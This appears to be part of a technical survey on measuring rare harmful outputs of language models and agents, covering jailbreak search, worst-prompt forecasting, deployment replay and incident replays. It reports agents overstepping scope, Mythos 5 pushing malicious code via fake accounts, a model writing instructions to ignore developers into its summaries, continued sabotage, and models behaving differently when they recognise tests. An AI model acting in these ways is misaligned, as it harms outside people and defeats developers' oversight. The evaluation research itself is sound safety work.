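In the first three rows, the tree proves that failures are possible where direct sampling found none. But softmax already implies this for most prompts, and a bound of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ is too small to cause concern. The last two rows show that a bound can be far below the true probability, because the probability of harm is spread over an enormous number of differently worded answers and the search adds up only a handful of them. For the bank robbery request, the bound is about 20 million times lower than the measured rate.

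The bound also depends heavily on the settings. For Llama-3.1-8B and the bomb request, allowing 20 tokens at each step instead of 10 raised the bound from 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. The extra tokens may have made flagged answers reachable, or the search may just have been luckier. The budget of 1,000 tokens is very small, and a larger one can only raise the bound.

The search can be more useful for the examples it finds. One path to flagged answers began with an odd token, "IAA", which had a low probability but kept appearing among the ten most probable tokens. A tester who drew a dozen answers would almost certainly have missed it.

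The calculation assumes that an unsafe beginning stays unsafe whatever follows, so the search can count its whole probability without exploring its continuations. This is true of the judges that Nazeri and colleagues mostly used, which flagged any answer containing a word from a short list, such as the names of three acids, but it may not hold for a judge based on meaning. Suppose a model starts to give unsafe instructions with a probability of one in a million but retracts them nine times out of ten, and the retracted answers are classed as safe. The true harm probability is then one in 10 million, and the "lower bound" is ten times too high. A tester can avoid this by counting only complete answers, which makes the search slower, or by defining harm as unsafe text appearing at any point. The second definition suits a chatbot whose users read the answer as it appears.

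Word lists introduce errors of their own. For example, one flagged answer listed the explosive, under another name, as one of its own ingredients. The bound is valid for the rule the judge follows, but it doesn't show whether that rule captures real harm.

A developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs an upper bound on the probability of an unsafe answer, which this method doesn't provide. In principle, the same tree could supply one by adding up the probabilities of the safe answers and subtracting the total from 1. But an answer that begins safely can still become unsafe, so the search would have to count complete answers, and a single ordinary refusal may have a probability of less than one in a billion.

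### Searches that find failures without measuring them

Some methods only try to find a failure, without estimating how probable failures are. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) define the jailbreak oracle problem as determining whether a given model, prompt and sampling method can produce a harmful answer with a probability above some threshold. They set the threshold relative to the probability of a typical answer of the same length, because any long text has a tiny probability. Their system samples some ordinary answers first, then searches the tree of possible answers, giving priority to partial answers that look promising.

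If the search finds such an answer, anyone can check it, and that settles the question. If it finds nothing, there may still be one in a part of the tree it didn't reach. Even a complete search would not determine the harm probability, because the threshold applies to one answer at a time. A model could give unsafe answers 10% of the time without any single one having a probability above one in a billion, if the 10% were spread evenly over a billion wordings.

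Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, search for varied answers instead. Their method starts many answers, drops those that resemble each other or look unpromising, and finishes the rest. It found failures on about as many prompts as large-scale independent sampling, using 8% to 29% of the computation. Weighted Ensemble also copies and discards partial answers, but it records a weight for each. Without the weights, the share of unsafe answers in the final set measures how well the search worked rather than how often the model fails.

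A failure found in this way can still help estimate the harm probability. If the tester can see the model's token probabilities, the probability of that one answer is a lower bound.

### Comparing the methods

Access often decides which method a tester can use. Weighted Ensemble, when it groups answers by the judge's score alone, needs only a service that lets the model continue an answer the tester has started. A developer with full access has more choice. The largest reported efficiency gain on harmful requests came from importance sampling, in tests by Angell and colleagues, but that method depends on a suitable proposal. Because the methods tend to fail in different ways, a developer can learn more about an important prompt by using two of them than by running one for twice as long.

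| Method | Access needed | What is guaranteed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Sending prompts and reading answers | An interval with a stated confidence, if draws are independent | Finds nothing when failures are much rarer than one per sample size |
| Importance sampling | Token probabilities from the model and from a less safe version | Correct on average, if the less safe version can produce every unsafe output | Misses a kind of harm that the less safe version rarely produces, and looks precise anyway |
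| Extrapolation from blended models | Logits from both models at every token | Nothing | The trend changes close to the original model, where there are no data |
| Splitting (Weighted Ensemble) | Continuing partial answers; activations improve the grouping | Correct on average for any grouping | Poor groups make it less precise than direct sampling |
| Markov chain | Continuing partial answers, and a score that rises gradually | Correct if the chains run long enough | The chain stays with one kind of output |
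| Tree search | Token probabilities; activations to guide the search | Never above the true value, if unsafe beginnings stay unsafe | The bound is millions of times too low |

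## Predicting failures in deployment from a set of test prompts

A developer may know the probability of a harmful response to each of a thousand test prompts, but users will send millions of other prompts. The measured probabilities can help predict failures on those other prompts, even if the model answered every test prompt safely. A probability of one in 100 is a much stronger warning than one in 10 million, and a test that records both prompts as safe loses this difference.

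### How the risks of many prompts combine

Suppose that n prompts arrive, the model answers each of them once, and prompt i has a harm probability of pᵢ. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the combined risk in three ways:

- Worst-prompt risk is the highest pᵢ among the n prompts.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose harm probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
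- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n answers is unsafe.

If the draws are independent, the chance that all n answers are safe is the product of the individual chances, so

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This is close to the sum of the probabilities as long as that sum is well below 1. A single prompt at 10⁻² therefore adds as much risk as 100,000 prompts at 10⁻⁷:

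| Prompts | Worst-prompt risk | Share above one in 1,000 | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0.1% |
| 9,999 at 10⁻⁷ and one at 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1% |
| 10 million at 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 63% |

In the second row, one prompt accounts for about 90% of the risk. A tester who picked 1,000 of those 10,000 prompts at random would have a 90% chance of missing it, and would then underestimate the aggregate risk by a factor of 11. In the third row, the aggregate risk is high even though no single prompt is risky, because enough prompts arrive. Jones and colleagues also found this in their experiments.

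### Why some prompts go so long without a failure

Testers who sample the same set of prompts repeatedly can track the share that has not yet produced a failure. For a single prompt, the chance of no failure in k samples is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. The share for a whole set often falls much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace this to differences between prompts. Both sets in this table have an average harm probability of 1%:

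| Samples per prompt | No failure yet, if every prompt is at 1% | No failure yet, if prompts are spread evenly from 0 to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 5% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.5% |

From 1,000 samples on, the right-hand column follows a power law in which a tenfold increase in samples reduces the share of prompts without a failure to a tenth. After k samples, most prompts with a harm probability well above 1/k have failed, and most with a probability well below 1/k have not. The share without a failure therefore depends on how many prompts have a harm probability close to zero.

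Suppose that the density of prompts near zero is C × pᵇ⁻¹, where C and b are positive constants. For small p, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to exp(−kp), and averaging over the prompts gives

share with no failure ≈ ∫ C × pᵇ⁻¹ × exp(−kp) dp = C × Γ(b) × k⁻ᵇ

Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(b) is constant for a given b. The even spread in the table has b = 1. If b is 0.5, more of the prompts have harm probabilities near zero, and taking ten times as many samples still leaves about a third of the prompts that had not yet failed without a failure. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions, if the share falls as a power law, the harm probabilities must be spread in this way near zero.

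They tested the explanation on earlier researchers' records of repeated jailbreak attempts against several models, using 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance of no success fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over prompts followed a power law for all the models except Llama 3 8B, where it fell faster. The attack had succeeded on every prompt for Llama 3 8B within the allowed attempts, so no group of very resistant prompts slowed the average's decline.

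A tester can use this to forecast how many more prompts will fail with further sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a curve to the harm probabilities of all the prompts, including a count of those with no failures so far, and calculate the power law from the curve. On artificial data with a known exponent b, this method's error in b was about a tenth of the error from extending the observed trend directly. But the count of prompts with no failures doesn't determine their harm probabilities. If a fifth of the prompts have no failures in 1,000 samples, their probabilities could all be one in 5,000 or all be one in a billion, so the forecast depends on the curve having the right shape where there are no measurements.

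### Forecasting the worst prompt

The safest prompts determine what happens when testers keep sampling the same set. When new prompts keep arriving, the riskiest ones usually matter more, and a larger deployment will include riskier prompts than any in the test. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate how much riskier. They first convert each harm probability into a score:

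ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. The score rises with p, from about −2.8 at one in 10 million to −1.5 at 1% and 0.37 at 50%. It has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to extrapolate than p itself.

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, shows that the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel family, for which

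S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β))

where μ and β set the distribution's position and width. For high scores the inner exponential is small, so S(ψ) is close to exp(−(ψ − μ)/β). Taking the logarithm gives a straight line:

log S(ψ) = a × ψ + b

with a = −1/β and b = μ/β. (This b is unrelated to the exponent in the power law for repeated sampling.) The riskiest 1 in n prompts are those with S(ψ) of at most 1/n, and the logarithm of 1/n is −log n. Solving −log n = a × ψ + b gives the score at which that group starts:

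ψ = −(log n + b) / a

The formula printed in their paper has log n − b, which is a sign error. Converting the score back gives p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

To find a and b, they take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a line to them by least squares. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score marks the top 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest marks the top 1 in 100. Suppose the fit gives a = −4 and b = −13:

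| Top 1 in | Score | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.52 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | −0.95 | 7.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.37 | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20 | 44% |

A developer whose worst test prompt fails once in 100 tries should expect a deployment of 100,000 prompts to include one that fails about once in four tries. The formula as printed would have given a 99% failure rate even for the worst prompt in 1,000.

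The result depends on the slope. A line through the same top 1-in-1,000 prompt would give 37% for the top 1 in 100,000 if its slope were −3, and 16% if its slope were −5. Ten points don't determine the slope very precisely, and Jones and colleagues warn that the forecast varies with which prompts happen to be in the test. Their reason for choosing the Gumbel family is only an analogy between searching more prompts for the worst one and training a model for longer, which improves its predictions along a similar curve. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on how well it forecasts.

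### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model without safety training write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 questions on dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test scores instead of only the highest ten.

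The paper's method was off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal fit. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that percentage and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors made little difference in absolute terms. Errors were smaller with more test prompts.

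The method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Even a perfect estimate for the top 1-in-n prompt would be below the actual worst of n prompts 63% of the time, because that is the chance that n prompts include at least one from the top 1 in n. The 34% rate therefore means the forecasts tended to be too high, which is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

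The advantage over the log-normal fit was larger for the other two measures. When Jones and colleagues forecast the share of prompts above a threshold that few or no test prompts had crossed, the average error was about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal fit. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 prompts had an average error of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5.

Another experiment, with no attacker, used 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. It measured how likely the model was, under each prompt, to choose a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, such as one that would increase its own power. For questions where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the worst-prompt forecast was off by 0.19 powers of ten on average, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit. A model's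 choice between two written options may not predict what it would do when free to act.

### Replacing the fixed answer

In most of the tests on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues chose one short harmful sentence for each question and calculated the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence. They did this because measuring the probability of any harmful answer would have required too much computation, with many answers sampled for each of 100,000 prompts per question. Their calculation takes one run of the model per prompt and no sampling. But it excludes even the same sentence with two ingredients swapped, so the result can be far below the probability of a harmful answer. It could also rank prompts wrongly if some tend to produce the same information in other words.

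Some tests instead used the probability of one key word in the sentence, given the words before it. This probability is higher, but it applies when an attacker can write the start of the model's answer.

As a check, they sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. The worst-prompt forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten. With 100 samples, though, the lowest nonzero probability that can be recorded is 1%, which limits the error to two powers of ten. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

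Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with importance sampling estimates, which cover every harmful answer that the judge recognises. They used the 7,725 rewordings of StrongREJECT requests from their study of how wording changes risk. They put a random 30% of these in a test set and used them to predict the worst-prompt risk among the remaining 70%. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a harm probability of at most τ, then

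chance that the worst of n new prompts is above τ = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of the test prompts have more than a 10% chance of producing an unsafe output, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will too. The predictions closely matched the results for the held-out prompts at a range of thresholds.

This was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the formula doesn't extrapolate. If no test prompt is above τ, the predicted chance is zero for any number of new prompts. The random split made the task easier still. Each request had 25 rewordings, so practically every request in the held-out set also had rewordings in the test set. The result shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, but holding out whole requests would have better tested how it handles new requests. A developer could combine the two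 methods by applying the straight-line forecast to importance sampling estimates, as Angell and colleagues suggest.

### When only the prompt is random

Under greedy decoding, a prompt either triggers a failure or doesn't, so the only randomness is in which prompt arrives. Wu and Hilton (2025) studied a simple version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, where the task was to estimate how often a random input makes a small model output one particular next token. They drew each input token independently from a simple source, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. They measured the probabilities of output tokens with about 4.3 billion samples, picked targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each estimation method the equivalent of 65,536 runs of the model.

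One group of methods searches for inputs that make the model produce the target token. These methods sample helpful input tokens more often than they normally occur, then reweight the results to correct for this, as importance sampling does for outputs. Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, can estimate the token's probability without finding any such input. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each activation into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to include some very rare events.

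Searching gave the more accurate estimates, and both approaches did better than ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know, partly to get rid of estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu's July 2026 follow-up avoided this adjustment with their measure, which stays finite when an estimate is zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the earlier method that overestimated in their tests, assumes that the two parts of an activation are independent but guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu attribute the overestimates to this assumption.

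This work is still far from real deployments. Both studies used models with one to four layers, random strings of tokens, and failures that consist of a single token. The search methods also require the exact probability of every input, and no formula gives the probability that a user will type a particular prompt. The reference values are also imprecise for very rare outputs, because 4.3 billion samples contain only about four occurrences of a one-in-a-billion event.

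### Replaying real conversations

A forecast from test prompts applies to deployment only if users send similar prompts. OpenAI therefore takes test prompts from ChatGPT's own traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
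2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Have another model grade the answers for known kinds of failure and look for new kinds.
4. Use the share of answers that fail as the forecast, and compare it with the rate in real conversations after release.

Averaging over randomly chosen conversations estimates the overall failure rate directly, so nobody has to measure the harm probability of each prompt. Williams and colleagues applied the method to four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, with about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of failure. These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers:

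| Kind of failure | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers revised these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at its results in use. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases studied.

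The rate of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. In 12 of them, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused failures before, was right in seven.

The simulation was less good at predicting failure rates. Overall, it did about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as the model before it. The simulation was closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, and for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The second comparison favours the simulation, because a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change. Still, reusing the old rates can never predict a change, which is what a developer most needs to know about.

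The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. This kept the users and the model the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. The simulation explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main fault was that the software generating the answers differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and has since corrected this.

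Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method identified the safer of two models 64% of the time. It is useful for comparing companies' models, but too inaccurate to tell which of two similarly safe models is safer.

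### Failures too rare to replay

Replaying each conversation once, like any direct count, can't reliably measure behaviour too rare to show up in the sample. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Searching for unknown kinds of failure is even less sensitive. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real answers from GPT-5.4 and could rule out only new kinds of misaligned behaviour more common than about one in 35,000. Even for that, they had to assume that the audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times.

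They suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for this afterwards. Suppose a filter flags one conversation in 1,000 as risky, and the model fails on one in 10,000 of those. Replaying a million flagged conversations would produce about 100 failures, and dividing the failure rate by 1,000 would give an estimate of one in 10 million for all traffic.

The conversations that the filter doesn't flag are harder to account for. If a million of them also produced no failures, then by the rule of three their failure rate could still be three in a million, which is 30 times the estimate. The total would therefore be reliable only with other evidence that the filter misses very few failures. A developer could get some of that evidence by using importance sampling to estimate harm probabilities for a random selection of unflagged conversations. Angell and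 colleagues regard estimates for ordinary prompts as a valuable next step, but haven't made them yet.

Extrapolating from the riskiest test prompts requires assumptions too. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of these. If the line fitted to the ordinary prompts had a = −4 and b = −13, it would predict a 7.6% success rate for the top 1-in-10,000 prompt instead of the true 50%, and a test that missed the unusual prompts would not reveal the mistake. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. They expect the method to work for much larger ones, but forecasting for a billion messages from 1,000 test prompts means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

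### Changes in users and in the model's behaviour

Even a perfect sample of past prompts goes out of date. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of failure, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to the model's hidden instructions may have caused some of the weekly variation. They suggest using the most recent conversations available. Even these can't include requests that only become possible with a new model or tool.

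Attackers can deliberately change the mix of prompts a model receives. If a prompt with a 23% harm probability makes up one message in 100,000, it adds about 2.3 failures per million messages. If people share it until it makes up one message in 1,000, it adds 230. Jones and colleagues didn't test their forecasts under a changing mix of prompts. In this example, their worst-prompt forecast would still be correct because the prompt's harm probability hasn't changed, but their aggregate forecast would be far too low.

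The sample can also leave out some of the service's conversations. OpenAI's simulations of ChatGPT exclude business accounts, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts may not hold for any of these, and people who want to hide what they are doing might well prefer Temporary Chats.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which would make measured failure rates too low. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own answers as real use or a test. In each group of conventional tests, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It gave that label to only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The model is therefore much less likely to recognise replayed conversations as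 tests than conventional ones, though this doesn't prove that it behaves the same way in replayed and real conversations.

The problem has become more pressing with newer models. The news site Transformer reported in September 2026 that mentions of being tested were much more frequent in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than in that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that the independent evaluator Apollo Research thought this made its own tests of Astra less informative. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

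Coding tasks are harder to replay than chats because the model's actions affect files and websites, and letting an unreleased model act on real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tool responses. When the simulator had little information, its runs were easy to spot, and a model comparing a real run with a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original run, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services, this rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

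## Assessing agents that take many steps

An agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and reading the result of each before choosing the next. Its trajectory is the whole sequence of actions, which can take hours and include thousands of steps. The harm probability of a task is the chance that at least one of those actions is unsafe, so a risk that looks negligible at each step can become serious when repeated over a whole task.

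### How a small risk per step adds up

Let hₜ be the chance that the agent fails at step t, given that it hasn't failed earlier. The chance of getting through all n steps safely is the product of the chances of getting through each one, so

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

If the risk is the same at every step, this gives:

| Risk per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
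|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

To keep the risk of an unsafe output during a 1,000-step task to one in 10,000, a developer needs an average risk per step of about one in 10 million.

The formula is correct even if the steps affect one another, because each hₜ already accounts for the earlier steps. But the result can be wrong if a tester measures a failure rate on isolated prompts or short tasks and uses it for every step of a long task.

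### Why a constant rate misleads

Failures may cluster in a few situations. Suppose that 99% of tasks carry no risk, while each step of the other 1% has a one-in-100 chance of failure. The average risk per step is one in 10,000, for which the table gives a failure rate of 9.5% on 1,000-step tasks. But only about 1% of tasks fail, because failures occur only in the risky tasks, nearly all of which fail.

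Assuming a constant rate can also greatly underestimate the risk. Suppose the chance of failure is one in a million at each of the first 900 steps, then one in 1,000 at each of the last 100, when the agent has run out of permitted approaches. A tester who measured only the early steps would predict a 0.1% chance of failure for the whole task, but the true chance is 9.6%.

This kind of clustering occurred in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models hacking exercises. An agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope on the real internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment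 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. If the 17 actions had been spread randomly across the 43 runs, they would have affected about 14 runs.

In some of the exercises, a mistake in the instructions put the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of its 10 runs with these instructions. AISI counted these attempts separately, so the seven can't be compared directly with the nine. AISI told Cyber Daily that the lack of an apparent solution pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. A test with only solvable exercises would not have revealed this effect.

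An agent's earlier actions become part of its prompt, so one unusual step can also raise the risk of every later step. On long tasks, agents periodically replace their history with a summary and continue from it. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that wrote instructions to ignore developer messages into its own summaries. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. A model that continues from one of them may have a very different probability of causing harm than one that continues from an ordinary summary.

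AISI tested whether models continue misconduct that is already under way. Four Claude models working on AI safety research never sabotaged it unprompted. When AISI started them partway through work that already included sabotage, they continued the sabotage in 0% to 7% of cases, depending on the model.

Agents may also notice mistakes and undo them, which lowers the risk. If an agent makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps on average, it has about a 63% chance of making at least one in a 1,000-step task. If it corrects 99% of its mistakes before they do harm, the chance of harm falls to about 1%. Corrections help less when an action takes effect immediately, such as sending an email to a stranger or publishing a file. A tester should therefore count mistakes and harm separately.

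### Reweighting a whole conversation

Angell and colleagues propose a way to extend importance sampling, which draws answers from a less safe model and reweights them, to conversations with several turns. The tester takes an opening message from a set of real ones and draws the answer from the less safe model. A simulated user, usually another language model, then writes the next message, and so on to the end. If xₜ is the model's answer at turn t, the weight of the conversation is

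weight = [P(x₁) / Q(x₁)] × [P(x₂) / Q(x₂)] × … × [P(xₙ) / Q(xₙ)]

P and Q are still the probabilities under the original model and the less safe one, but both are now conditional on the conversation so far. The rest of the calculation is the same as for single answers.

The probabilities of the user's messages cancel out of the weight because the same simulator writes them whichever model is answering. But the estimate applies to the simulated user, and it will be wrong for real users if they would have replied differently. For an agent, the tester would also have to simulate the results of its actions, including files, websites and other people.

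Angell and colleagues leave this to future work. The weights could be a serious obstacle because they multiply across turns. Even if each answer's weight is limited to 32, the limit for 20 turns is 32²⁰, or about 10³⁰. The tester could keep the limit at 32 by using the less safe model for only one randomly chosen turn in each conversation. This would suit failures that start with one bad answer, but not those that need several unlikely answers in a row.

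### How much repeated runs of one task differ

The most direct way to test an agent is to repeat a whole task, as AISI has done with a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. This test measures ability rather than safety, but it shows how much the outcome can vary when the model and the task stay the same. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's results, reports that Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model finished it in six of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of 10.

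With only 10 runs each, chance could explain the difference between the two versions. The 95% intervals are 7% to 65% for three successes and 26% to 88% for six.

These results also allow a rough check of the constant-rate assumption. If every step were equally hard, a 30% chance of finishing would mean a 3.7% chance of getting stuck at each step, and the runs that got stuck would have completed an average of about 12 steps. The seven unfinished runs completed an average of about 18, which suggests that the harder steps come later, although seven runs are too few to be sure.

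Under the same assumption, cutting the chance of getting stuck from 3.7% to 1.6% per step would raise the chance of finishing from 30% to 60%. The same arithmetic applies to a harmful plan with many steps, so if a model fails to complete one only because it gets stuck, a modest gain in ability could greatly increase the harm it does.

Repeating long runs millions of times is impractical. In a group of incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, each run took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. After a failure, though, an investigator can restart the run just before it and repeat only that part.

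### Replaying an incident

In the most serious of the July cases, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise, then used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. This is a supply-chain attack, which aims to reach a target through software the target installs. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code. They edited the summary, let the model continue for up to 50 turns and counted how often it went on with the attack. Another program simulated realistic results for the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

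They wrote 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section explicitly forbidding the attack, the model continued it in three of 25 samples (12%, 95% interval 2.5% to 31%).

The model's decision to continue therefore depended little on chance. From that point, it attacked almost regardless of the evidence about who would be hurt, and only a direct prohibition made much difference. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such a prohibition would usually appear in the developer's or user's instructions, not in a summary, so the 12% may not apply to ordinary use.

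They also asked the model directly about the same situation. After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently did the same. Asking a model whether an action is acceptable is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will take that action.

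A replay measures only the last part of the risk:

chance of the incident = chance of reaching that point × chance of attacking from there

If an agent reached such a point in one run in 10,000 and always attacked from there, every replay from that point would end in an attack, but the chance of the incident would still be one in 10,000 per run. Investigators also choose runs to replay because something went wrong in them, so the results are weak evidence about the average task.

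Anthropic used the same approach in September 2026 on earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. These also happened during hacking exercises, which a configuration mistake had left connected to the internet. In one incident, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from several points in the record, it kept attacking in most of the reruns. The original stop may have been luck, and one safe run of an agent is weak evidence, just as one safe answer to a prompt is.

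In another incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 on the same exercise all attacked the same real company, which shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. If those were the only runs of that exercise, the attack rate was above about 40% with 95% confidence. The model had identified the company as real but treated it as a permitted target. Adding clues that the attack was unauthorised made the model much less likely to proceed. This failure therefore came largely from the situation too, but different information would have prevented it.

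### Telling chance from circumstance

To find out whether the July incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why runs stopped short of this:

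| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main stated reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
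| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The right-hand column helps distinguish models with similar rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 did not attempt the attack mainly because it expected the attack to fail. The rate could be higher in an easier setting, or for a more capable successor with the same tendencies.

An average of 60% could mean that Mythos 5 had a 60% chance of attacking in every exercise, or that it always attacked in 60 exercises and never in the other 40. A tester can tell these apart by running each exercise twice. In the first case, the two runs would have different outcomes in about 48% of exercises (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), while in the second they would always match. If a few situations reliably produce the behaviour, the developer can look for what they have in common and change the training or the instructions. If the behaviour can occur by chance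 in any situation, the developer has to lower its probability in all of them.

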